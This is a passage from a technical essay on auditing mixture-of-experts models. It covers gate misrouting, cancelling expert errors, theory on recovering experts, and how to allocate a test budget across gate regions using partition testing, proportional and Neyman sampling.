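| 2 | none | 0.77 | 87% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 2 | strong | 0.33 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | none | 0.96 | 38% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 8 | weak | 0.88 | 86% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 8 | strong | 0.34 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.34 |

With two groups and no penalty, the experts looked excellent and the gate was right for 87 percent of claims, yet the model did worse than one plain regression. The errors on the other 13 percent must have been very large. An $R^2$ of 0.21 means that the squared error was 79 percent of the variance. If the correctly routed claims had the same average error as all claims do when the group is known, they contributed about 20 percentage points of that, and the misrouted claims contributed the other 59. The average squared error on a misrouted claim was then about 20 times that on a correctly routed one.

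A slightly less accurate gate made the predictions much worse. When Gitman and colleagues instead assigned each claim to the group with the nearest centre, 80 percent of the claims went to the correct group and $R^2$ fell to −0.15. A negative value means the predictions were less accurate than using the average length of stay for every patient.

Weighting the experts by the random forest's probabilities raised $R^2$ from 0.21 to 0.40 without changing the experts or the gate. For most claims, one expert still received most of the weight, but when the probabilities were more evenly split, blending the predictions avoided the largest errors. Blending reduced squared error, but a blended prediction may match neither group, as with the two buildings.

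The figure of 0.77 is misleading in a different way. The plain regression leaves 70 percent of the variance unexplained. An analyst could put claims above the regression line in one group and claims below it in the other, then shift the line up for the first group and down for the second. By the earlier calculation, this would remove 64 percent of the remaining variance if the errors were normally distributed, giving an $R^2$ of about 0.75 without finding any real difference between the groups. For eight groups the same calculation gives 0.98, against the 0.96 that Gitman and colleagues observed. Lengths of hospital stay are not normally distributed, so the comparison is rough, but grouping by outcome alone could explain most of the apparent quality of these experts. Gitman and colleagues treat the figures with known groups as a very loose upper bound on what a prediction method could achieve.

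They formed the groups on training and test claims together, so the test outcomes influenced the groups, and the results with a gate may be slightly too good. In a separate cross-validated comparison, their best model with a learned gate had an $R^2$ of 0.38, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary random forest.

The best result in that comparison came from a model in which Gitman and colleagues required all patients from the same hospital to be in the same group. The hospital is known for every new patient, so the gate could look up the group in a table of about 2,000 hospitals instead of predicting it. This model reached 0.45, or 0.47 when they averaged ten runs. An auditor could read every entry in the table, and would only need to ask what happens to a patient from a hospital that isn't in it.

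### Scoring the experts and the gate separately

These results bear directly on the five-expert model. In the earlier example, expert E failed on 20 percent of the inputs in its gate region. Suppose that E is in fact very good at the inputs it was designed for and fails on only 0.1 percent of them. But a fifth of the inputs in its region are ones that A should have handled, and E fails on all of those:

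$$f_E = 0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.20$$

An engineer who tests E on the inputs it was meant to handle will report a failure rate of 0.1 percent. All five experts would pass such a test, but the model would still fail on 20 percent of the inputs that reach E. An auditor should therefore score each expert on the inputs the gate actually sends it.

The auditor also needs a separate score for the gate, because the remedy depends on the cause. Here, correcting the gate would remove nearly all of the failures in E's region, while retraining E on its intended inputs would do almost nothing. The amount of error, or the number of failures, that misrouted inputs add is a more useful score than the gate's accuracy alone. If these are its only mistakes, the gate in this example is right on 99.8 percent of all inputs, yet its mistakes cause two thirds of the model's failures.

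When the experts are separate predictors, the auditor can measure this by running each failed input through the other experts. If none of them produces an acceptable output, correcting the gate would not have helped. If another expert succeeds, the gate may have misrouted the input, or that expert may just have been lucky. Suppose all five experts guess independently on a yes-or-no question. When the chosen expert is wrong, at least one of the other four will be right 15 times out of 16. An auditor who blamed the gate each time would repeat the mistake of an analyst who trusts the 0.64, because both pick the best group after seeing the outcome. Before blaming the gate, the auditor should check whether the same other expert also does better on fresh inputs of the same kind.

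Clusterwise regression gives no rule for how many inputs the auditor needs for each of these scores. Gitman and colleagues split their data at random, which suits an estimate of average error but leaves small groups with few test cases. Rules for allocating a limited number of tests come mostly from research on software testing. The experiments with clusterwise regression also provide no evidence about harm. Their outcomes are quantities such as house prices and lengths of stay, and their usual measure, squared error, penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, even if only one of them is dangerous. A good overall fit also doesn't prove that each regression is correct. The next section covers the theory on that question.

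The auditor should also compare a routed model with a single model on the same test inputs. In the insurance experiment, the two experts scored 0.77 when judged only on how well each fitted its own group, against 0.30 for a single regression. With the gate in place, the two experts scored 0.21, below the single regression. Fitting the single model takes little work when the predictor is simple. The auditor can then compare the two models in each gate region as well as overall, since a routed model may do better on average and still do worse in E's region. If it does, the developer could send those inputs to the single model until the gate or the expert is fixed.

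## When a good overall score says something about each expert

Suppose a model has two experts under soft routing, and the right answer for any input $x$ is $x$ itself. One expert outputs $x+1$ and the other $x-1$. If the gate weights them equally, the model outputs exactly $x$. Experts that output $x+5$ and $x-5$ would also give exactly $x$, so we can't tell from the model's output which pair it contains as long as the weights stay equal. A small change in the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, exposes the errors, because the first pair then gives $x+0.2$ and the second gives $x+1.0$.

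### Errors that cancel

A short identity shows how much error a blend can hide. Write $y$ for the right answer, $f_i$ for the output of expert $i$, $g_i$ for its weight and $f$ for the blended output. Then

$$(y-f)^2 = \sum_i g_i\,(y-f_i)^2 \;-\; \sum_i g_i\,(f_i-f)^2$$

The first sum is the experts' average squared error, and the second measures how much they disagree. The identity comes from Krogh and Vedelsby's *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for any weights that sum to one. For the experts at $x+5$ and $x-5$ with equal weights, both sums are 25, so the blend has no error. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the average error stays at 25 but the disagreement falls to 24, so the blend has a squared error of 1.

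The disagreement does not depend on $y$, so an auditor who can read the experts' outputs can measure it on inputs without known answers. If the blend is accurate and the experts agree, they must be accurate too. Suppose the blend's mean squared error is 0.04, the mean disagreement is 0.06, and an expert always receives at least a quarter of the weight. That expert's mean squared error is then at most $(0.04+0.06)/0.25 = 0.4$. If the disagreement were 25, the limit would be about 100, and the good overall score would be almost no evidence that the expert is accurate.

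Training on the error of a blend, as systems did before 1991, encourages experts to make errors that cancel out. It can even push an expert away from the right answer, as Hinton explains in his lecture notes on mixtures of experts. If the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 8 and 14, their average is 11. Training then lowers both outputs, although the first was already too low. The 1991 method avoids this, but Jacobs (1997) showed in *Bias/Variance Analyses of Mixtures-of-Experts Architectures* that mixtures of experts produce biased experts whose estimates are negatively correlated, so one expert's estimate tends to be higher when another's is lower.

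Cancellation leaves a model vulnerable to losing an expert. *ACE* (2026) describes skipping some of the active experts to save computation, and derives how far this shifts the output. The shift equals the share of gate weight removed times the distance between the average outputs of the skipped and retained experts. Dropping one expert shifts the output by 1 in the first pair and by 5 in the second, though both pairs had perfect scores before.

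### Recovering the experts from the fitted whole

Statisticians study a related question. If a model closely fits data that a set of true experts generated, are its fitted experts close to the true ones? Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, answer it for a mixture like DeSarbo and Cron's, with gate weights in place of the fixed proportions. The model picks one expert at random from the active set $S(x)$, with probability $g_j(x)$, and the outcome is that expert's value $h_j(x)$ plus normally distributed noise:

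$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j \in S(x)} g_j(x)\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(y;\; h_j(x),\; \sigma^2\right)$$

They define the separation between experts as the smallest average distance between any two of them:

$$\Delta = \min_{j \neq \ell}\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|h_j(X) - h_\ell(X)\bigr|$$

Two experts can therefore agree at some inputs and still be well separated on average.

With $n$ training examples, the error in the fitted distribution of outcomes shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, however close together the experts are. The individual experts can be much harder to recover, because errors in their values and in the gate weights can offset each other. Suppose that at some input the true experts give 0.1 and −0.1 with equal weights, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A fitted model has experts at 0.2 and −0.05, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Its outcomes have the same mean and variance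 as the true ones, but their skewness is about 0.0015 instead of zero. Detecting that difference would take at least 2.7 million or so outcomes at that input, the number needed to reduce the standard error of the measured skewness to 0.0015. If only one expert were active, about 100 outcomes would be enough to estimate its value with a standard error of 0.1.

The bounds that Nguyen and colleagues prove get worse as the experts get closer together, and they do so faster when more experts are active at once. With all $k$ experts active, the bound on the experts' error grows as the separation to the power $-(2k-2)$. With $K$ active, where $K$ is at least 2, the power is $-(2K-2)$. With one active expert, the bound does not depend on separation at all. For a model with five experts, halving the separation has these effects if everything else in the bounds stays the same:

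| Experts active per input | Bound on expert error, up to constants | Effect of halving the separation |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | $\Delta^{-8}\sqrt{\log n/n}$ | 256 times larger |
| 2 | $\Delta^{-2}\sqrt{\log n/n}$ | 4 times larger |
| 1 | $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ | none |

A developer would need about 65,000 times as much training data to offset a bound 256 times larger. The increase in the bound is smaller if the experts form clusters that are far apart, because the size of the largest cluster then replaces $k$ in the exponent. If all five experts are active and form one cluster of three and one of two, halving the distances within the clusters makes the bound 16 times larger. This result also requires the fitted experts to stay near the right clusters, which a good overall fit does not guarantee.

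### One active expert

Under hard routing, no other expert can offset the selected expert's error. So if the model fits the outcomes closely, the function that the gate selects at each input does too, even if two experts are identical.

Failure rates give a similar guarantee for the model with experts A to E. No term $w_i f_i$ in the overall failure rate $F$ can be negative, so none can exceed the total, and

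$$f_i \le \frac{F}{w_i}$$

If the model fails on exactly 0.5 percent of inputs, the limit set earlier, the highest possible failure rate for each expert is:

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic share | 50% | 30% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Highest possible failure rate | 1% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 12.5% | 50% |

The overall result is strong evidence about A and very weak evidence about E. The auditor has only an estimate of $F$, and dividing it by a small share magnifies any error. If the estimate is 0.1 percentage points too low, the ceiling is 0.2 points too low for A and 10 points too low for E.

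When two or more experts are active at once, the same calculation applies to each set that runs together. It gives an upper limit on how often their combined output fails, but either expert in a pair could still be badly wrong on its own.

### Exposure

An expert's exposure is the range of inputs on which the gate activates it, and how often those inputs occur. In the electricity example, the hot-weather line predicted −100 kilowatt-hours for a 14 °C day. Under hard routing, the gate never uses that line at 14 °C, so training did not correct it there and no test of the complete model would reveal the error. The error would matter if someone later adjusted the gate or reused the expert in another model. An auditor's results for an expert therefore apply only to the inputs that the current gate sends it, and the expert needs to be tested again if the gate changes.

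Rare gate regions limit the theory too. When two or more experts are active, Nguyen and colleagues prove recovery only in regions whose probability exceeds a threshold they set. The other regions add an error of the order of the square root of their total probability, because the overall error is a root mean square. If the error in these regions can be as large as $c$, and they contain a fraction $w$ of all inputs, they can contribute up to $c\sqrt{w}$. Regions that make up 1 percent of inputs can therefore contribute up to $0.1c$, and reducing this to $0.01c$ means leaving out no more than 0.01 percent of inputs.

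Lowering the threshold extends the guarantee to more regions but weakens it, since two experts that differ clearly on average may be nearly identical within a small region. Nguyen and colleagues work out this tradeoff for linear experts with Top-2 routing, assuming that the distances between experts are all of similar size. Their bound on the error over all regions shrinks only as $(\log n/n)^{1/14}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes about 16,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for the selected function under hard routing.

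A fitted expert may also match one true expert in one region and a different one in another, so good results in several regions do not show that it matches the same true expert everywhere.

A simpler model without a gate has a similar problem with rarely seen components. *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies data drawn from several normal distributions in fixed proportions. When the number of distributions is known, one of the paper's bounds grows in inverse proportion to the smallest share. The bound is ten times larger when the smallest share is 1 percent of the data than when it is 10 percent.

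The theorems in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* assume conditions that real models rarely meet. The noise variance must be known and equal for all experts, the fitted model must have the correct number of experts, and training must find the best fit. Ordinary fitting methods often miss the best fit, as clusterwise regression showed. If the model has too many experts, several may jointly fit one true expert, and *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) finds that such experts are slower to recover. The rates are also only upper bounds, and nobody has yet proved that the errors must be this large, so the exponents may be too pessimistic.

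A sparse language model, with its many layers of gates and experts, is also far more complicated than this model. The theorems explain why a model can fit well even when some of its experts are bad, but an auditor cannot use them to calculate how far to trust an expert in a language model.

### Networks that add their experts' outputs

The Gaussian model also combines experts differently from most neural networks. Each of its outcomes comes from one expert, so experts at $x+5$ and $x-5$ would produce outcomes clustered around two distant values. If the noise were small enough, anyone could distinguish these outcomes from those of experts at $x+1$ and $x-1$. Only experts that are close together, relative to the noise, are hard to tell apart. When a network adds its experts' weighted outputs, only the sum is visible, so even experts that are far apart can cancel each other exactly.

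Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024) analyse networks of this second kind in *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts*. Changes in the gate weights between inputs can reveal what the experts are doing, as the move from equal weights to 0.6 and 0.4 did. But training must also learn the weights, and an error in the gate can offset an error in the experts. For example, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 on the experts $x+1$ and $x-1$ give $x+0.1$, as do weights of 0.51 and 0.49 on $x+5$ and $x-5$.

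This problem is worst for linear experts. The error of the whole network still shrinks at about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, but the error in the experts shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$, and possibly only as $1/\log n$. At that rate, halving the error means squaring the number of training examples, say from a thousand to a million. The electricity predictor's experts are straight lines, so it would have this problem if it had a learned soft gate. The error shrinks much faster for experts built from smooth nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid, provided that every expert's output depends on the input. The rate is then about $n^{-1/2}$, or $n^{-1/4}$ where several fitted experts together approximate one true expert.

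A standard mixture-of-experts layer in a language model adds together the full-length lists of numbers that its selected experts return, as *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) explains. Any expert can therefore cancel part of what another contributes. The paper proposes a layer in which each expert fills only its own positions in the list. This prevents such cancellation within the layer, although later layers can still combine the results.

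When a layer adds up the weighted outputs of several experts, the gate's weights are a poor guide to which experts are helping. *Beyond Routing* (2026) tested this on OLMoE, a language model that runs eight experts per token in each layer. The experiment kept the eight experts, their outputs and their total weight fixed, and changed only how that weight was divided. Giving all of it to whichever expert was best reduced the model's prediction loss by about 0.02. The expert with the highest gate weight was the best choice 17.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a random pick, and the rank correlation between weight and usefulness was 0.03.

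Some of that reduction in loss may come from choosing the best of eight with hindsight, the same problem that made groups in clusterwise regression look too good. Redistributing the weight by one fixed rule slightly increased the loss. But hindsight does not explain why the weights predicted usefulness so poorly. An auditor should not skip an active expert just because the gate gives it little weight.

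## How to divide a test budget among the experts

Suppose an auditor can run 1,000 tests on the model with experts A to E. If the auditor draws them at random from traffic, about 500 will reach A and 10 will reach E. The auditor could instead set those same numbers in advance, give every expert 200 tests, or concentrate on the experts that seem most likely to fail. Software-testing researchers have compared such options since the 1980s for ordinary programs, which have no gate. They divide a program's possible inputs into non-overlapping regions, and in partition testing the tester chooses how many tests each region gets. Their results apply to a model with hard routing because its gate regions don't overlap and together cover every input.

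### The chance of finding a failure

If a model fails on a fraction $F$ of inputs, one random test passes with probability $1-F$, and $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-F)^n$. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-F)^n$$

If the auditor instead draws $n_i$ tests from gate region $i$, where the failure rate is $f_i$, the chance is

$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-f_i)^{n_i}$$

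Proportional sampling gives each region tests in proportion to its traffic share, so A to E get 500, 300, 150, 40 and 10. For three patterns of failure, the chances of finding at least one failure in 1,000 tests are:

| Which experts fail | Random | Proportional | 200 per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| E on 20% of its inputs, the others on 0.1% | 0.950 | 0.960 | almost 1 |
| Only E, on 20% | 0.865 | 0.893 | almost 1 |
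| Only A, on 0.4% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.551 |

The first row is the earlier example of a model that passes overall despite a bad expert. Random testing will probably find some failure in it, but that failure may come from A or B. The second row shows the chance of finding one of E's failures.

In the second and third rows, the model fails on 0.2 percent of all inputs. Equal shares make failures easier to find in a small expert but harder to find in a large one. They give E 20 times as many tests as proportional sampling does, so the auditor will almost certainly find its failures. But they also cut A's tests from 500 to 200, and the auditor then misses A's failures 45 percent of the time.

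### The early comparisons

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos found in simulations that partition testing was little better than random testing, although many testers had assumed it must be much better because it uses knowledge of the program. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, report that each simulated program had 25 or 50 regions, with one test in each. A region had a 2 percent chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9 percent of them. With 25 regions, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests divided among the regions. Random testing could therefore take less effort overall if dividing up the inputs took much work. That argument is weaker for a routed model, because the gate has already divided the inputs.

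Hamlet and Taylor found that random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing when they varied the number of regions, the tests per region and the failure rates. They had expected to find conditions that clearly favoured partition testing. The results also changed little when the inputs within a region nearly all failed or nearly all passed, although testers had thought this uniformity made partition testing work.

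They then made the regions with high failure rates less likely to receive random inputs, as with expert E. Random testing went from being about 90 percent as effective as partition testing to as low as 77 percent. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing the tests helps only if it puts more of them where failures occur. They proposed giving extra tests to suspect parts of a program, such as a routine with a history of failures or one that changed late in development. In a routed model, the suspect parts might be experts that had few training examples or lost the most accuracy in compression.

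Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used mathematical analysis instead of simulation to show that partition testing can do better than random testing, equally well, or worse. It does well if one region has a very high failure rate, because even a single test there will probably fail. It can do many times worse if the failures lie in large regions that get few tests. They also proved that partition testing does at least as well as random testing when all regions are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. This result rarely applies to gate regions because their sizes can differ greatly, as with A, which receives 50 times as much traffic as E.

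### Why proportional sampling is safe

Chen and Yu removed the requirement of equal sizes in 1994. They proved that proportional sampling has at least as good a chance of finding a failure as random testing, wherever the failures lie. A short derivation shows why. With $n_i = n w_i$, where $w_i$ is the traffic share of region $i$, the chance that every test passes is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-f_i)^{n w_i} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-f_i)^{w_i}\right)^{\!n} \le \left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(1-f_i)\right)^{\!n} = (1-F)^n$$

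The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights. The two sides are equal only if every region has the same failure rate.

In 2000 Chen and Yu also proved the converse, that any other allocation can do worse than random testing. Any such allocation gives some region less than its proportional share, and random testing does better if all the failures lie in that region and its failure rate is low enough. The third row of the table shows an example with equal shares.

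Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, set out the assumptions behind these theorems:

- The regions do not overlap.
- The tester draws tests independently and could draw the same input twice.
- Both methods use the same total number of tests.
- The tester knows nothing about where failures lie.

In the theorems, a region's size is the number of possible inputs it contains, and all those inputs are equally likely. The derivation above also works if a region's size is its share of traffic, provided the auditor draws each region's tests at random from the traffic that reaches it.

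Exact proportions often require fractions of a test. With 50 tests, experts A to E would get 25, 15, 7.5, 2 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm that first gives every region one test, then gives each further test to the region with the fewest tests relative to its size. Here, the experts get 24, 15, 8, 2 and 1. After rounding, random testing could do slightly better for some patterns of failure, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

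Proportional sampling is safe, but the gain is usually modest. In one experiment, researchers planted errors in published programs and used an extreme form of the method, dividing the inputs into as many equal-sized regions as there were tests and running one test in each. It improved on random testing by about 7.5 percent on average and by 27 percent at most. Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes a strong method behave like a weak one, and that the difference from random testing was small in simulations. Chen and colleagues answered that they had never called it the best allocation. It protects a tester who doesn't know where the failures are, and it ensures that every region gets at least one test.

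An auditor who has some idea which experts fail more often can do better. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* that moving tests from a region with a lower failure rate to one with a higher rate never reduces the chance of finding a failure. The tester needs to know only which region is worse, not by how much. Chan and colleagues advise against putting every test in the worst region, even though this result alone would favor it, because a program may have several faults and tests in one region cannot reveal those elsewhere.

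These methods assume that the auditor can tell whether an output is acceptable. When the right answer is unknown, they can instead check whether related inputs give consistent outputs. For example, the sine of an angle shouldn't change when the angle increases by 360 degrees. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, adapt proportional sampling to this kind of testing and prove that it again does no worse than random selection. Their experiments on eight programs, with 184 deliberately introduced faults, agreed with the theory.

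### When nobody knows the failure rates

Early mathematical comparisons treated each region's failure rate as a fixed number, but an auditor doesn't know these rates before testing. *Partition testing vs. random testing* (Gutjahr, 1999) showed that this uncertainty favours partition testing. If the rates are independent random quantities with the same expected value, partition testing can be up to $k$ times as likely to find a failure as random testing, where $k$ is the number of regions.

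Suppose that each of the five experts independently has a 1 percent chance of failing every test, and otherwise never fails. Partition testing, with one test per expert, would find any broken expert, so its chance of finding a failure is $1-0.99^5$, or about 4.9 percent. Five random tests would mostly go to A and B, so their chance is about 2.6 percent. If A received nearly all the traffic, the random tests would usually check only A, and partition testing would be almost five times as likely to find a failure.

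Gutjahr's result depends on the assumption that a small region is as likely to be bad as a large one. In routed models, small regions may be more likely to be bad, because their experts often have fewer training examples. But the assumption is a judgement about the model, and an auditor who has reason to suspect A should not rely on it.

Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, also defended partition testing, and argued that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a useful conversion from that paper. Any division of $n$ tests has the same chance of finding a failure as $n$ random tests of a program with failure rate

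$$\rho = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-f_i)^{n_i/n}$$

If E fails on 20 percent of its inputs and the other experts on 0.1 percent, equal shares give $\rho \approx 4.4$ percent, while the model's overall failure rate is 0.3 percent. Dividing the tests equally is then as effective as random testing of a model that fails about 15 times as often. If only A fails, on 0.4 percent of its inputs, $\rho$ is about 0.08 percent, less than half the overall rate of 0.2 percent.

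A developer may care more about reliability in use than about the chance of finding some failure. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared testing methods by how often the program fails in use after developers fix whatever the tests revealed. In some cases, the method that found failures most readily left the program less reliable than another method would, because it tended to find faults that hardly matter in use. Tests that resemble real traffic tend to find the most frequent failures first. Frankl and colleagues measured a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, so the comparison could change if some failures do much more harm than others.

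### What a run without failures proves

If an expert fails on at least a fraction $t$ of its inputs, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability at most $(1-t)^n$. To rule out such an expert with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs enough tests to bring this probability below 5 percent:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-t)}$$

For $t = 1$ percent, each expert needs 299 tests. An expert that fails on 1 percent or more of its inputs would pass all 299 less than 5 percent of the time. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ tests with no failures. Passing every test does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the expert's failure rate is below 1 percent, because that chance also depends on how likely such a rate was before the tests.

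If all 1,000 tests pass, the auditor can calculate a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate of each expert considered separately, and on that of the whole model:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional tests | 500 | 300 | 150 | 40 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Upper limit | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.2% | 26% | 0.30% |
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
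| Upper limit | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.74% |

If the model passes all 1,000 tests when they are divided in proportion to traffic, E could still be failing on a quarter of its inputs. Dividing the tests equally lowers that limit to 1.5 percent but more than doubles the limit on the whole model's failure rate, because A, which handles half the traffic, could then be failing on as many as 1.5 percent of its inputs.

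The number of tests needed for all five experts depends on what the auditor will claim. If the auditor will make a positive claim only when all five pass, 299 tests each are enough, because a bad expert would still have to pass its own 299. If the auditor wants to publish a separate limit for each expert, even when others fail, each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 23 percent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses this problem for large collections of possible failures that testers have never observed. A simple solution is to allow each limit only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, which requires 459 tests per expert, or 2,295 in total.

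Random draws are a slow way to collect tests for a rare expert. Since E handles 1 percent of traffic, an auditor would have to draw about 29,900 inputs to get 299 that reach it, and about 33,000 to be 95 percent sure of getting that many. Judging the outputs usually takes the most work, so an auditor who can run the gate alone can pass every input through it and judge only the outputs for those it sends to E. Writing new inputs for E takes less collecting, but the limit then applies to inputs like those and not necessarily to the traffic E receives.

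A few practical points affect whether the limit holds:

- The tests must be close to independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question may all pass or fail together, so they provide far less evidence than 300 separate questions.
- A rare kind of input within a region needs its own tests. A random sample of 299 inputs to A has a 22 percent chance of missing the unusual units that appear in one input in 200.
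- One failure changes the calculation. An auditor who plans to allow one failure needs 473 tests to support the same limit. If they plan 299 tests, see one failure and only then extend the run to 473, the chance of passing an expert with a 1 percent failure rate rises to about 7.6 percent.
- A repaired expert needs fresh tests. As Hamlet and Taylor point out, tests that exposed a fault lose their significance once a developer has fixed it.

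Showing that a failure rate is very low requires far more tests. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a program must pass about 4.6 million tests to give 99 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a million inputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. A test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 percent. But it barely helps to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from 0.05 percent, because a model with the higher rate would produce the same clean result 77 percent as often as one with the lower rate.

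Targeted tests can provide more evidence per attempt. Kaur describes a procedure that would make an unsafe model fail 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If one attempt produces no failure, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. A procedure that makes safe and unsafe models fail equally often provides no evidence, however often they fail. For a suspect expert, an auditor should therefore look for tests that a sound expert would pass and a damaged one would probably fail.

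### Estimating the overall rate from unequal samples

An auditor who gives some experts extra tests can still estimate the overall failure rate. If $x_i$ of the $n_i$ tests in region $i$ fail, the estimate is

$$\hat F = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\frac{x_i}{n_i}$$

This is the weighted sum of failure rates from earlier, with each rate replaced by its estimate. Suppose each expert gets 200 tests, E fails 40 of them, B fails one, and the others fail none. The raw proportion is 41 failures in 1,000, or 4.1 percent. The correct estimate is $0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.30 \times 0.005 = 0.0035$, or 0.35 percent. B's single failure adds three-quarters as much as E's 40, because each of B's tests represents 30 times as much traffic as each of E's.

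The auditor can get the traffic shares from logs of which expert handled each input. Nobody has to judge any outputs for this, so the sample can be very large. Without reliable shares for current traffic, the overall estimate will be unreliable however many tests each expert gets.

The best allocation for this estimate is not proportional sampling. The estimate's variance is $\sum_i w_i^2 S_i^2/n_i$, where $S_i = \sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result in region $i$. Statisticians have known since Neyman's work in 1934 that the variance is smallest when

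$$n_i \propto w_i S_i$$

This rule gives more tests to regions that are large or have unpredictable results. An expert that almost always passes needs relatively few tests, and so does one that almost always fails, since a small sample is enough to show either. With 1,000 tests, the standard error of the estimated overall failure rate, in percentage points, would be:

| Allocation | E fails on 20%, others on 0.1% | Only A fails, on 0.4% |
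|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Proportional | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 200 per expert | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Neyman, with true rates known | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the first case, Neyman's rule assigns 113 tests to E instead of 10. In the second, it assigns all 1,000 to A, which makes sense only if the auditor is certain that the other four experts never fail. However, the rule requires the experts' failure rates, and an auditor who already knew them would not need to test.

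A common solution is to test a small pilot sample in each region and use the results to allocate the remaining tests, as *Position* (2025) proposes for repeated tests of language models. This can go badly wrong when failures are rare. An expert that fails on 1 percent of its inputs has an 82 percent chance of passing every test in a pilot of 20. If it does, the estimated standard deviation of its results is zero, and the rule gives it no more tests.

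*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) reports experiments in which methods that relied directly on small pilot samples sometimes performed more than ten times worse than the ideal allocation. The paper's method repeatedly draws a plausible variance for each region and gives the next test to the region where it would reduce the error most. A region with few tests has a wide range of plausible variances, so it keeps receiving tests. On a real set of online comments, this method reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7 to 14 percent compared with dividing the tests equally among regions.

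Other methods protect against the same mistake more simply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a lower limit on each estimated variance and a minimum number of tests for each region. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids a pilot sample. It runs a smaller model ten times on each input and uses the uncertainty in the answers to guess where the larger model's results will vary most. This might miss a fault in a single expert of a routed model, because the smaller model doesn't have that expert.

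The gain over proportional sampling may also be small. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used automatic scores to decide where human judgements would be most useful. In one comparison, this reduced the mean squared error by 3 percent with scores from one model and by 7 percent with scores from another. The results depended on the data and on the model that supplied the scores, and in other cases the approach increased the error.

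Morikawa and colleagues note that if the cost of a test varies by region, the best allocation is proportional to $w_i S_i/\sqrt{c_i}$, where $c_i$ is the cost of a test in region $i$. If checking E's outputs requires a specialist who charges four times as much, E should get half as many tests, relative to the other experts, as it would if costs were equal.

### Allowing for the harm that failures do

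An overall failure rate counts every failure equally. If a failure in region $i$ does an amount of harm $h_i$, the expected harm per input is $\sum_i w_i h_i f_i$. Chen and colleagues report a result that Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos published in 1993 for this case. When the auditor expects no failures and wants the lowest possible upper limit on expected harm, the best allocation is

$$n_i \propto w_i h_i$$

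When all failures are equally harmful, this is the same as proportional sampling. But if a failure by E does 50 times as much harm as a failure by any other expert, perhaps because E handles drug doses, E should get as many tests as A, which has 50 times E's traffic. With 1,000 tests, A and E would each get about 336, B 201, C 101 and D 27.

An auditor who wants to estimate expected harm, rather than bound it, should combine this rule with Neyman's and make $n_i$ proportional to $w_i h_i S_i$. In either case, the harm figures are judgements, and they can affect the allocation as much as the traffic shares do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that, for AI agents whose work passes through a series of milestones, a run without failures limits the total risk only if the auditor has a model of how much harm each failure would do. When risks are rare in that setting, the most efficient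 audits divide their tests equally among the milestones where there is risk to measure. This result does not justify equal shares for experts, because milestones are not gate regions, but it shows that the right allocation depends on how failures lead to harm.

### When to set a minimum for each expert

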